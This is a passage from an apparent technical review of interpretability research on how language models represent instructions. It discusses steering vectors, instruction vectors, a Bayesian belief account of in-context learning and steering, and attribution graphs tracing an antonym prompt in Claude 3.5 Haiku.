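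This result is interesting, but a function can succeed without revealing much about the model's own procedure. The model computes each set of activations from its own prompt and never turns one into the other. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the matrix M has almost 17 million entries, so it could combine a probe that detects the number of people with a steering vector that makes the model say that number. Such a function would succeed whenever the number is linearly readable, whatever the model does when asked to count. Sutter and colleagues raised a stronger form of this objection to nonlinear alignment maps.

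The weak results for the nonlinear class also don't establish that an affine function is enough. The network had a single hidden layer of 512 units, fewer than an activation has coordinates, so it couldn't even reproduce every affine function. Cheng and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that it gives only a lower bound on what nonlinear functions could explain.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's tests with reworded prompts are more encouraging. They fitted functions to three rewordings of the question about emotion and tested them on the activations for the original wording. In Llama, these functions did almost as well as functions fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For questions about artistic style in LLaVA, this was true mainly in deeper layers. An instruction's effect on the activations therefore seems fairly stable under rewording, which is one of the requirements for a concept.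 The effect was less stable across texts, because a shift fitted on the stories explained much less in the deeper layers when applied to passages in different writing styles.

### Instruction vectors in several layers

A change in the last token's activation could come from anything earlier in the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for where a model first represents the instruction. They copied activations from the end of an instruction into a prompt without one. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which tests whether the instruction's effect on the answer passes through a particular activation. They measured the change in the correct answer's score and in its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the most probable next token, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

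The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages: the base model, after training on example responses, and after further training on which responses people prefer. They tested eight tasks, including pairs with the same input but different instructions, such as giving the antonym or the comparative of an adjective. Copying activations helped most at particular layers, and the researchers call the activations there instruction vectors.

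These vectors support the linear representation hypothesis in one respect. A linear probe identified the task from the activations with more than 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction. Accuracy was also above 98% for the base models, so a model can learn to tell these instructions apart without instruction tuning.

The vectors' effects were less simple. Copying two layers together often helped much more than copying either one. For the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 were among the best pairs, although each did far less by itself. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the vectors superadditive, meaning that

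f(x_i and x_j together) ≥ f(x_i) + f(x_j)

where f is the effect on the answer and x_i and x_j are the activations copied in layers i and j.

Suppose a later part of the model computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the amounts of two concepts. The result is 1 if both are 1, but 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. A probe could read both concepts perfectly, but an experiment that added only one of them would find no effect. The linear representation hypothesis could therefore be right about how a model stores concepts even if some directions have no effect on their own. A threshold like this might explain why steering in SAIF failed with a few features and worked with more.

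The evidence that real instruction vectors behave like this is weaker than the paper claims. One problem is that reciprocal rank can make additive effects look strongly superadditive. Suppose copying either layer raises the answer's score by the same amount, and copying both raises it by twice as much. The answer's rank might go from 100 to 50 with either layer and to 2 with both. The gains in reciprocal rank would then be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, even though the effects on the score simply add up. The researchers also measured scores, which avoids this problem, but they chose the pairs for their significance test by rank.

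The significance test seems to contain an error as well. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers recorded a 1 if the inequality held and a 0 if it didn't. A suitable t-test would compare the share p of ones with 0.5, using

t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/99)

The paper reports very large negative values, such as −985.0. The test gives exactly this value if p is 0.5 and is compared with 50 instead of 0.5. The correct value would be 0. On the same assumption, the tests of layer pairs include a value of −4,901, which means that the inequality held for 99 of the 100 prompts, and a value of −4,999, which means that it held for only one. Some pairs may well be superadditive, but the paper's claim that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks doesn't follow from these tests.

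The comparison between stages of training matters less in this test. Copying was most effective in similar groups of layers in the two tuned versions, but in different groups in the base model. In the 7-billion-parameter models, copying also improved the answer more after tuning, while the smaller models showed no clear trend. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning refines representations that the base model already has.

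### Tracing paths without an intervention

If the effects of separate changes aren't additive, changing one component at a time can give a misleading picture of how a model uses an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that leaves the activations unchanged. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input. For example, a step that sets negative numbers to zero turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). For this input, multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0 gives the same result.

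Once every step is linear, the model's output is a sum of contributions from separate paths, each running from an input token through the layers to the output. There are far too many paths to compute them all, so the researchers followed each attention head only to the token or tokens it attended to most. They then counted the paths that would each, by itself, put the correct answer among the 100 most probable tokens.

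In the 1-billion-parameter models, most of these paths usually started at the last token of the instruction. The main exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." There, more paths started at the first full stop than at any other token, and the request is already complete at that point. This fits the view that a model represents a task as soon as it has processed the request, before it reaches the input.

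The paper also describes instruction vectors as circuit selectors, meaning that different instructions use nearly the same attention heads in early layers, and the resulting vector then determines which heads become active later. This would be an important step towards explaining how a request leads to an answer. However, the similarity scores in the main text compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, so they don't directly test the claim, which is about different tasks. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed for each prompt, so it can't show that the instruction vector caused those weights. To test that, one could insert the vector for "antonym" into a prompt for comparatives and check whether the heads typical of antonyms become active.

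### Learning the strength of steering from prompts

One can also test whether an instruction amounts to a direction by building a steering method that imitates the instruction as closely as possible. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) has a model reply to a prompt that contains an instruction, then runs the model on the same reply with the instruction removed from the prompt. At each token of the reply, the difference between the two activations is the instruction's contribution. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A standard steering vector imitates this poorly because it adds the same amount at every token.

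Their method keeps a single direction z but lets its strength depend on the activation A:

A_new = A + α · max(0, A·w + b) · z

where α sets the overall strength, and training determines w, b and z. If w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the activation (5, 1) receives 3z (with α = 1), and (1, 4) receives nothing. This is more flexible than a shift, but it still can't regroup the four stories completely. With z along the emotion axis, it could move the joyful stories 4 away from the sad ones, but the two topics would also stay 4 apart.

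Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method in two ways. One minimises the difference from the activations that the instruction produced, and the other makes the reply to the instruction more likely, regardless of the activations. They steered either one layer or all layers. The table shows how often four models followed the format instructions from Stolfo and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
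|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Vector of Stolfo and colleagues, rerun | 29.0% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 30.8% |
| One layer, trained on activations | 29.3% | 39.0% | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| One layer, trained on replies | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| All layers, trained on activations | 48.8% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| All layers, trained on replies | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
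| Written instruction | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

The best versions produce replies that score close to those from the written instruction in three models, but about 14 percentage points lower in Gemma 2 9B. The flexible strength matters a great deal, since a vector of constant strength in one layer, also trained on replies, reached only 11.6% in Phi-3 and 10.7% in the smaller Gemma.

But the versions trained to imitate the instruction's effect on the activations were not the best at following instructions. For several types of instruction, this training barely reduced the difference from the prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that a single direction cannot capture what these instructions do. Part of the gap arises simply because five of the format types contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, and the method has no way to receive it. Without those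 types, the all-layer version trained on replies did better than the written instruction in three of the four models.

Personality traits were easier to imitate. At the same level of coherence, the all-layer version trained on activations expressed the requested traits slightly more than prompting did in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7, out of 100) and clearly more in Qwen 2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6). For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, this version matched the instruction's activations from layer 10 onwards more closely than paraphrases of the instruction did. A single direction per layer may therefore describe well how a model takes on a trait, but not how it carries out every format instruction.

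The same analysis shows why successful steering is weak evidence about what an instruction does. The methods that steer only one layer made the activations at that layer less similar to the prompted ones than they were without steering, though the similarity rose again in later layers. A vector can thus produce the requested behaviour from activations that the written instruction would never produce.

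### Steering a single token

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, imitates a different property of prompts, which is that an instruction enters the model once, before the reply. Most steering methods intervene at every token the model writes, but Prefix Steering adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few.

Zhu and Zhu justify this with a proof about a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last word of a user's text has weight 1 and value 2, and an instruction token after it has weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1·2 + 3·6 = 20 with a total weight of 4. Without the instruction, changing the last word's activation to give it weight 4 and value 5 would produce the same output, because the word would contribute 4·5 = 20 with the same total weight. They prove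 that a suitable change exists whenever a token's weight can be changed without changing its value.

The proof covers much less than a whole model. It constructs a change for one later token, but other tokens may weight the instruction differently. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with the number of instruction tokens and of steered tokens. Different heads may also require incompatible changes. The main experiments use standard difference-in-means vectors instead of the changes from the proof. The main text describes the two as highly correlated, while the appendix describes them as only partially aligned.

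The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a solution to a mathematics problem with the answer either in a box or in plain text. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and it reduced the models' accuracy less on other questions or on the mathematics itself. Written instructions worked well for positive replies, polite replies and boxed answers, while steering worked better for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a written request for plain text has to overcome that tendency.

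The results on mathematics are the most relevant to instruction following, because the model writes its reasoning between the steered tokens and the final answer. The model could retain the requested format through the altered activation of the last prompt token, to which every later token can attend, or through the text it has written under steering. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. One test would be to give the reasoning written under steering to the same model without steering, and let it write only the final line. If the line still had the requested format, the text would be enough to convey the instruction. If not, the format would depend on activations that the text doesn't preserve, and researchers could look there for a lasting representation of the request.

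## Prompt examples and steering as changes in belief about a concept

A steering vector can change a model's behavior in the same way as examples in a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both change the model's degree of belief in a concept. They treat the concept as a hidden variable that the model has to infer from the prompt. In their account, examples add evidence for the concept, while steering changes the model's prior, which is its degree of belief before seeing any evidence. Their main experiments did not test written instructions, but the account gives a precise way to ask what an instruction contributes.

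### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traced in-context learning to ordinary pretraining. A model predicts the next word of a document better if it infers what the document is about. It can use the same ability on a list of word pairs such as "ant" and "fourmi", where the hidden concept is translation into French. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on artificial text with hidden concepts, and in-context learning appeared in both.

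A Bayesian learner weights each possible concept by its prior probability and how well it predicts the examples. For example, suppose the concept is a coin's bias, and the learner considers every bias equally likely at first. After seeing h heads in t flips, it should assign heads on the next flip a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + t). After three heads in four flips, this is 4/6, or about 67%.

Language models follow this pattern only roughly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with biased expectations about coins but then update them broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. In *BayesBench* (2026), which used sequences of 100 flips, predictions usually moved in the right direction. But small models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger models' predictions frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

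*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies a stricter test. A Bayesian learner can't expect its own prediction to move in a particular direction. In the coin example, another head would raise the prediction from 4/6 to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The expected new prediction is (4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6, the same as the current one. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is good evidence that models aren't exact Bayesian learners, but a Bayesian formula could still describe their average behaviour well.

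### From prior odds to behaviour

Suppose the concept c is the persona of someone who hates travelling, c′ is its absence, and x is a list of answers that such a person would give. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior odds:

o(c|x) = p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first bracket holds the prior odds. The second, the Bayes factor, measures how much better the persona predicts the answers than its absence does. If the prior odds are 1 to 50 and the answers are 100 times as likely under the persona, the posterior odds are 2 to 1, which is a belief of 67%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

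log o(c|x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the belief itself is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the log-odds:

p(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log o(c|x)))

The next step is to say how the evidence grows with the number of examples, N. In the simplest theory every example that fits the persona adds the same amount, so the evidence is proportional to N. But earlier studies had found that the benefit of examples falls off as a power of their number. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α and add up the contributions:

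A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so 16 examples provide only twice as much evidence as four. This discount comes from observed learning curves, not from Bayes' theorem, under which independent and equally informative examples would each add the same amount of evidence.

For steering, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis and take the log-odds to be a linear function w·v + k of the activation v, where k is a constant. Adding m times a direction d then gives

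w·(v + md) + k = (w·v + k) + m(w·d)

Steering thus adds its strength m times a constant a = w·d, whatever the prompt contains. Because the addition doesn't depend on the prompt, they count it as a change in the prior. With b for the prior log-odds without steering, their final equation is

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

They also assume that the model's probability of giving the persona's answer equals its belief in the persona, so the sigmoid of this sum predicts behaviour. (An intermediate equation in the paper reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, which would make examples lower the belief.) Belief reaches 50% where the log-odds are zero:

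N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −4 + √N. The table compares these with the log-odds when steering adds a·m = +2.

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Belief | Log-odds, steering +2 | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | +2 | 88% |
| 36 | +2 | 88% | +4 | 98% |

Without steering, the model needs 16 examples for its belief to reach 50%. With positive steering it needs only four, which would otherwise produce a belief of about 12%. Steering worth −2 would raise the number needed to 36. The positive steering adds 38 percentage points with four examples but only 10 with none, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. A small change in the number of examples or the steering can therefore change behaviour abruptly near the 50% point.

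### Persona questions and flipped labels

Each prompt in the main experiments asked whether a statement was something the model would say. A persona that hates travelling, for example, would answer no to "I would love to see Japan" and yes to "I am happiest at home". The experiments actually used five personas that models rarely adopt by themselves, three with antisocial traits and two with nihilistic views. Each persona had 1,000 statements, half calling for yes and half for no, so a model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

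The prompts contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of examples, sampling 100 prompts for each, and averaged the model's probability of the persona's answer. They repeated this at steering strengths between −10 and 10, using a difference-in-means vector in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering had worked best in a preliminary test.

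They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model. To test the predictions, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted behaviour at the missing strengths. They also tested harmless traits that models already favour, such as openness, and a task in which a fixed rule gave financial sentences the wrong sentiment labels. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual behaviour.

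| Experiment | Held-out behaviour | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Favoured traits, such as openness | 0.87 | – |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The sentiment result is useful because the task has three possible labels and no persona. The task also required many more examples than the personas, which the 70-billion-parameter model adopted after only a few.

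These correlations are impressive for an equation with four fitted numbers, but the test was easy. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so behaviour at strengths 0.3 to 0.5 could be predicted from behaviour at 0.2 and 0.6. The data used for fitting also included every number of examples, at other strengths. And with enough examples the models gave the persona's answer almost every time, so any curve that rises at about the right place would correlate well with their behaviour.

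A harder test would be to fit b, γ and α to prompts without steering, fit a to steering without examples, and then predict the results of all the combinations. If the two effects add, these predictions should need no further fitting. Another test would be to fit the equation to prompts with at most eight examples and predict behaviour after 64. It would also help to compare the equation with other S-shaped curves. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a law with separate terms for the prior, the efficiency of learning and the probability of each example. In GPT-2 models, it was about as accurate as existing non-Bayesian laws, so its advantage was that people can interpret its terms.

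### Where the equation breaks down

Under very strong steering, the probability of the persona's answer fell to 50%, even after long lists of examples. According to the equation, belief should approach 100% as steering gets stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the breakdown to activations outside the range where the model's belief is linear.

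The breakdown also shows a problem with treating the probability of an answer as a belief. A model might answer yes half the time because it is undecided between two personas or because it can no longer process the question, and the equation assigns a belief of 50% in both cases. Checking whether the strongly steered model can still answer simple factual questions would help distinguish the two.

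*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) offers a possible reason for the limited range. It found that, in numerical tasks, models' beliefs lie along curved surfaces in activation space. A short step in a straight line stays close to such a surface, but a long one leaves it. Nobody has yet shown that beliefs about personas have the same shape.

The poorer fit for favoured traits (0.87) is less striking, but for these traits belief sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than predicted. In Phi-4 Mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues give three possible reasons: the model represents belief nonlinearly, their method finds the wrong vectors, or the model lacks the concept. The equation fits all three if a is set to zero, so it can't explain why steering failed.

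One exploratory result fits the account less well. Vectors computed from prompts that contained several examples steered less strongly than vectors of the same length computed from a single question. Their direction also changed abruptly once the prompt contained one example. If examples and steering moved a single belief along a single direction, one would expect the vectors to be more similar. But difference-in-means vectors can pick up other properties of the prompt, and the paper does not explain the result.

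### Belief as an explanation

An explanation should predict behaviour, and this account does so better than many steering experiments because it predicts the combined effect of examples and steering. A researcher who has fitted the equation can calculate how many examples a steered model needs before it adopts a persona.

However, the researcher chooses the concept, and this choice affects the equation only by determining which answers count as fitting the concept. Suppose the answers that fit "hates travelling" are also the ones a cautious person would give. A researcher who called the concept "cautious" would get the same data, the same four numbers and the same correlation. One could tell the two concepts apart by showing the model answers about travel and then asking it about savings accounts.

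Dividing the possibilities into one concept and its complement is also too simple for most instructions. If a user asks for French, the complement includes English, Spanish and German. An example in Spanish is evidence against English but doesn't make French more likely than Spanish. With several languages, the equation would need separate odds for each pair, and a steering vector for French might change some of these odds more than others.

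Even the gradual change in belief may be an effect of averaging. Suppose 12 of the 100 prompts lead a model to adopt the persona completely and the other 88 have no effect. The average is 12%, the same as if each prompt had produced a belief of 12%, so we can't tell from the averages alone whether the change is gradual or sudden. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), an earlier paper led by Bigelow, suggested that a model may select a single concept and switch suddenly to another as examples accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than the raw data, and compare this with findings that groups of people can reason optimally when individuals don't.

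A good fit also doesn't show that the concept exists inside the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, that the log-odds between any two tokens, such as yes and no, change linearly with steering strength. This matches the belief equation, but the derivation doesn't assume that the model has beliefs. The design of the persona questions does rule out the simplest alternative, that the vector only makes "yes" more likely, because such a vector would help with half of the statements and do equal harm with the other half. Later layers must therefore combine the vector with the content of the statement, as we would expect if the vector represented a concept.

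In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs directly in the activations. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful or disgusted a story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, from activations recorded while the model read the story without being asked about emotions. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In general, steering one emotion had larger side effects on emotions that lay closer to it in the ratings (r = 0.65).

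This goes beyond a single concept and its complement, and it connects a belief to something that can be read from the activations. But the researchers chose the emotions by hand, and probes for a set of arbitrary concepts did almost as well, with an error of 0.11. An explanation of instruction following also needs to include the model's goal, such as writing a sad story, which is different from a belief that a story is sad. These experiments didn't measure goals.

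### Written instructions as prior or evidence

An instruction could enter Bayes' theorem as evidence or as a prior. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat it as evidence about the task, because users with a given task in mind write some instructions more often than others. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description of the task as a prior. The choice makes no difference mathematically, because a learner can use the result of updating on one piece of evidence as its prior for the next.

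It does make a difference in the belief equation, where the value of further evidence shrinks as examples accumulate. Suppose the instruction "Answer as someone who hates travelling" has the same effect as steering worth +2 when there are no examples. If it acts as a prior, the log-odds with N examples are −4 + 2 + √N. If it acts like four additional examples, they are −4 + √(N + 4). The two formulas agree when N is 0 and then diverge:

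| Examples | No instruction | Instruction as prior | Instruction as four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 24% |
| 12 | 37% | 81% | 50% |
| 32 | 84% | 97% | 88% |

One could test which is right by running the persona experiment with and without the instruction at each number of examples and comparing the log-odds. A constant gap would mean that the instruction acts as a prior, while a shrinking gap would mean that it acts as evidence of the same kind as the examples. The gap could also grow, if the instruction makes the model give each example more weight. The instruction should always come directly before the final question. If it came at the beginning, adding examples would move it further from the answer, and that distance alone might weaken its effect.

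Measuring the instruction's influence in probabilities would be misleading here. Tong and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an instruction's influence on the output probabilities generally falls at least exponentially as examples are added, but this would happen even if the instruction were a prior of constant strength. In the table, the instruction as a prior always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 38 percentage points after four examples and by only 13 after 32.

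Existing experiments are similar to this one but don't settle the question. When Gupta and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and also showed them flips, the flips influenced the models more than the stated bias did. Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of a description more exactly, as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. Models saw a few numbers that varied around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. A description gave a likely value for the mean and a standard deviation for that estimate.

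A description with a standard deviation of 30 is as precise as (60/30)² = 4 examples. If the description puts the mean near 510 and two examples average 570, a Bayesian predictor should answer (4 · 510 + 2 · 570)/6 = 530. A description with a standard deviation of 10 is as precise as 36 examples. In the experiment, descriptions this precise helped a Bayesian predictor as much as about 35 examples would, and they helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol by about the same amount when the models could reason before answering. When the models answered without reasoning, the descriptions helped Claude only as much as about 6 examples would, and GPT-6 Sol only as much as about 10.

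Some models can therefore use a description as a prior, but perhaps only by working through the arithmetic in writing. The task is also quite different from a request for French, because the description was a fact with a stated precision, while "Answer in French" sets a goal and includes no number for weighing it against contrary examples. In the conflicts between instructions and examples that Camassa and Shiller studied, models differed widely in how much weight they gave the instruction.

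Instructions and examples may not act on the same representation. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to a task when the prompt described it, and the 20 that contributed most when the prompt gave examples. The two groups shared only four heads in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the vectors from both groups usually helped more than adding either one, but in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

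Measuring activations during the persona experiment would test whether an instruction changes the same belief as steering does. Suppose the fitted value of a is 4, so that adding the steering vector once raises the log-odds by 4. If the instruction moves the activation in the steered layer by half that vector, the log-odds should rise by 2. If they rise by 2 but the activation has hardly moved along the vector, the instruction must work by another mechanism, even if it affects the answers in the same way as a change in the prior.

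## Tracing concepts from the request to the answer

Steering and probing test one direction at a time, and the belief equation describes only how answers change, so none of them traces a request through the model to its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their most useful example for instruction following is a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small". To complete it, a model needs an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the word "small") and a language to answer in.

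### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. In each layer, the neurons of the network that follows attention often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for this second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features and only a few are active at a time. But an autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation, producing the second network's output from its input:

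a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream in layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activity of that layer's features, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitated output ŷ^ℓ also includes contributions from features in earlier layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

A model with this substitute in place is a replacement model. It makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the real and the imitated outputs. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and its features affect each other linearly. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

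A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of s and w_(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a feature that promotes "grand" receives input from a feature for large size (activity 2, weight 1.5), a feature for French text (activity 4, weight 0.5), and an error term of 1. Its total input is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the two features account for five sixths of it.

An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and its links show how the nodes affect each other. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program keeps only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. Researchers name the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they make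 more likely, and group similar features by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not fit the names to the results.

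### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est", which it completed with "grand", and prompts with the same meaning in English and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts were similar. Features for size were active on the word for "small", and antonym features were active at the last token. Together, these activated features for saying "large". Other features at the last token detected the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and language-specific features selected the word. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

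The researchers then replaced one part at a time.

| Part replaced | Source of the new features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Prompt in another language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

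In the first two results, features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. By contrast, the function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues took from French examples retained some information specific to French.

This comes closer to a concept-level explanation than steering with one vector does. When a vector for German works, we can't tell whether the language or something else in the vector caused the effect. Here, each replacement changed one part of the answer and preserved the other two, as expected if the model followed a procedure with three variables. If it had stored "opposite of small" as a single unit, inserting the features for "hot" should not have produced an opposite of "hot". Replacing the operation also made the intermediate features for saying "large" less active, as the graph predicts. The researchers also report that features earlier in the graph did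 not change, but this is weaker evidence, since later layers can't affect earlier ones.

One weakness of this experiment is how strongly the researchers had to intervene. To change the operation, they made the synonym features six times as active as in the synonym prompt. The answer switched at about four times the synonym prompt's level in all three languages, which supports a shared mechanism, but activity this high may never occur in ordinary use. The features may capture only part of the synonym operation and need amplifying to compensate, or extreme activity may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

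The experiment also gives less evidence about language instructions than about operations. Nobody asked Haiku to answer in French. The language features detected that the text was in French, which is closer to a belief than to the goal of answering in French. A better test would be the English request "Give the opposite of 'small' in French", where the prompt and answer are in different languages. If the model still represented the surrounding text as English but activated the features for French output, the graph would show how the word "French" sets a goal.

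The shared features for saying "large" often had stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages, so Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default. To measure how common shared features are, they compared the features active in each paragraph with those active in its translation. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

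### Planning a rhyme

The same method provides some of the evidence about planning that probes could not. A request for a rhyming couplet requires the model to end the second line with a rhyme. In the couplet that Peng and colleagues cite, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the second line so that it led naturally to "habit".

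The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. When they changed the features at different tokens in one example, only the change at the line break had an effect. So a representation of a future word can influence the words before it, which a probe that predicts the future word can't establish. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

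### Errors and missing links

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. A researcher who finds no clear path from "French" to a French answer therefore can't conclude that the model has no such path.

The replacement model is one source of failure. In tests on a separate 18-layer model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. These tests included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Error terms correct the replacement's output for a particular prompt, but people can't interpret them, and the graph doesn't show where they come from.

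Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at an error term. With transcoders that could write to only one layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

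The errors can be much worse for unusual wording. When a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. This is a problem for a method that should show whether a concept survives rewording, because the features may disappear from the graph while the model still understands the request.

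Interventions support the links the researchers found, though not perfectly. One feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. A short path from "small" to "large" is therefore more trustworthy than a long account of a whole reply.

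Using the model's own neurons avoids error terms. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are", with all other neurons held at their average activity. They used the neurons inside each layer's second network and estimated each neuron's contribution with a more accurate method than earlier comparisons had used. They also repeated the antonym case in this model but found no single feature for "antonym". The operation could be spread over several neurons. It could then still be explained in terms of concepts, but the concept would be harder to identify.

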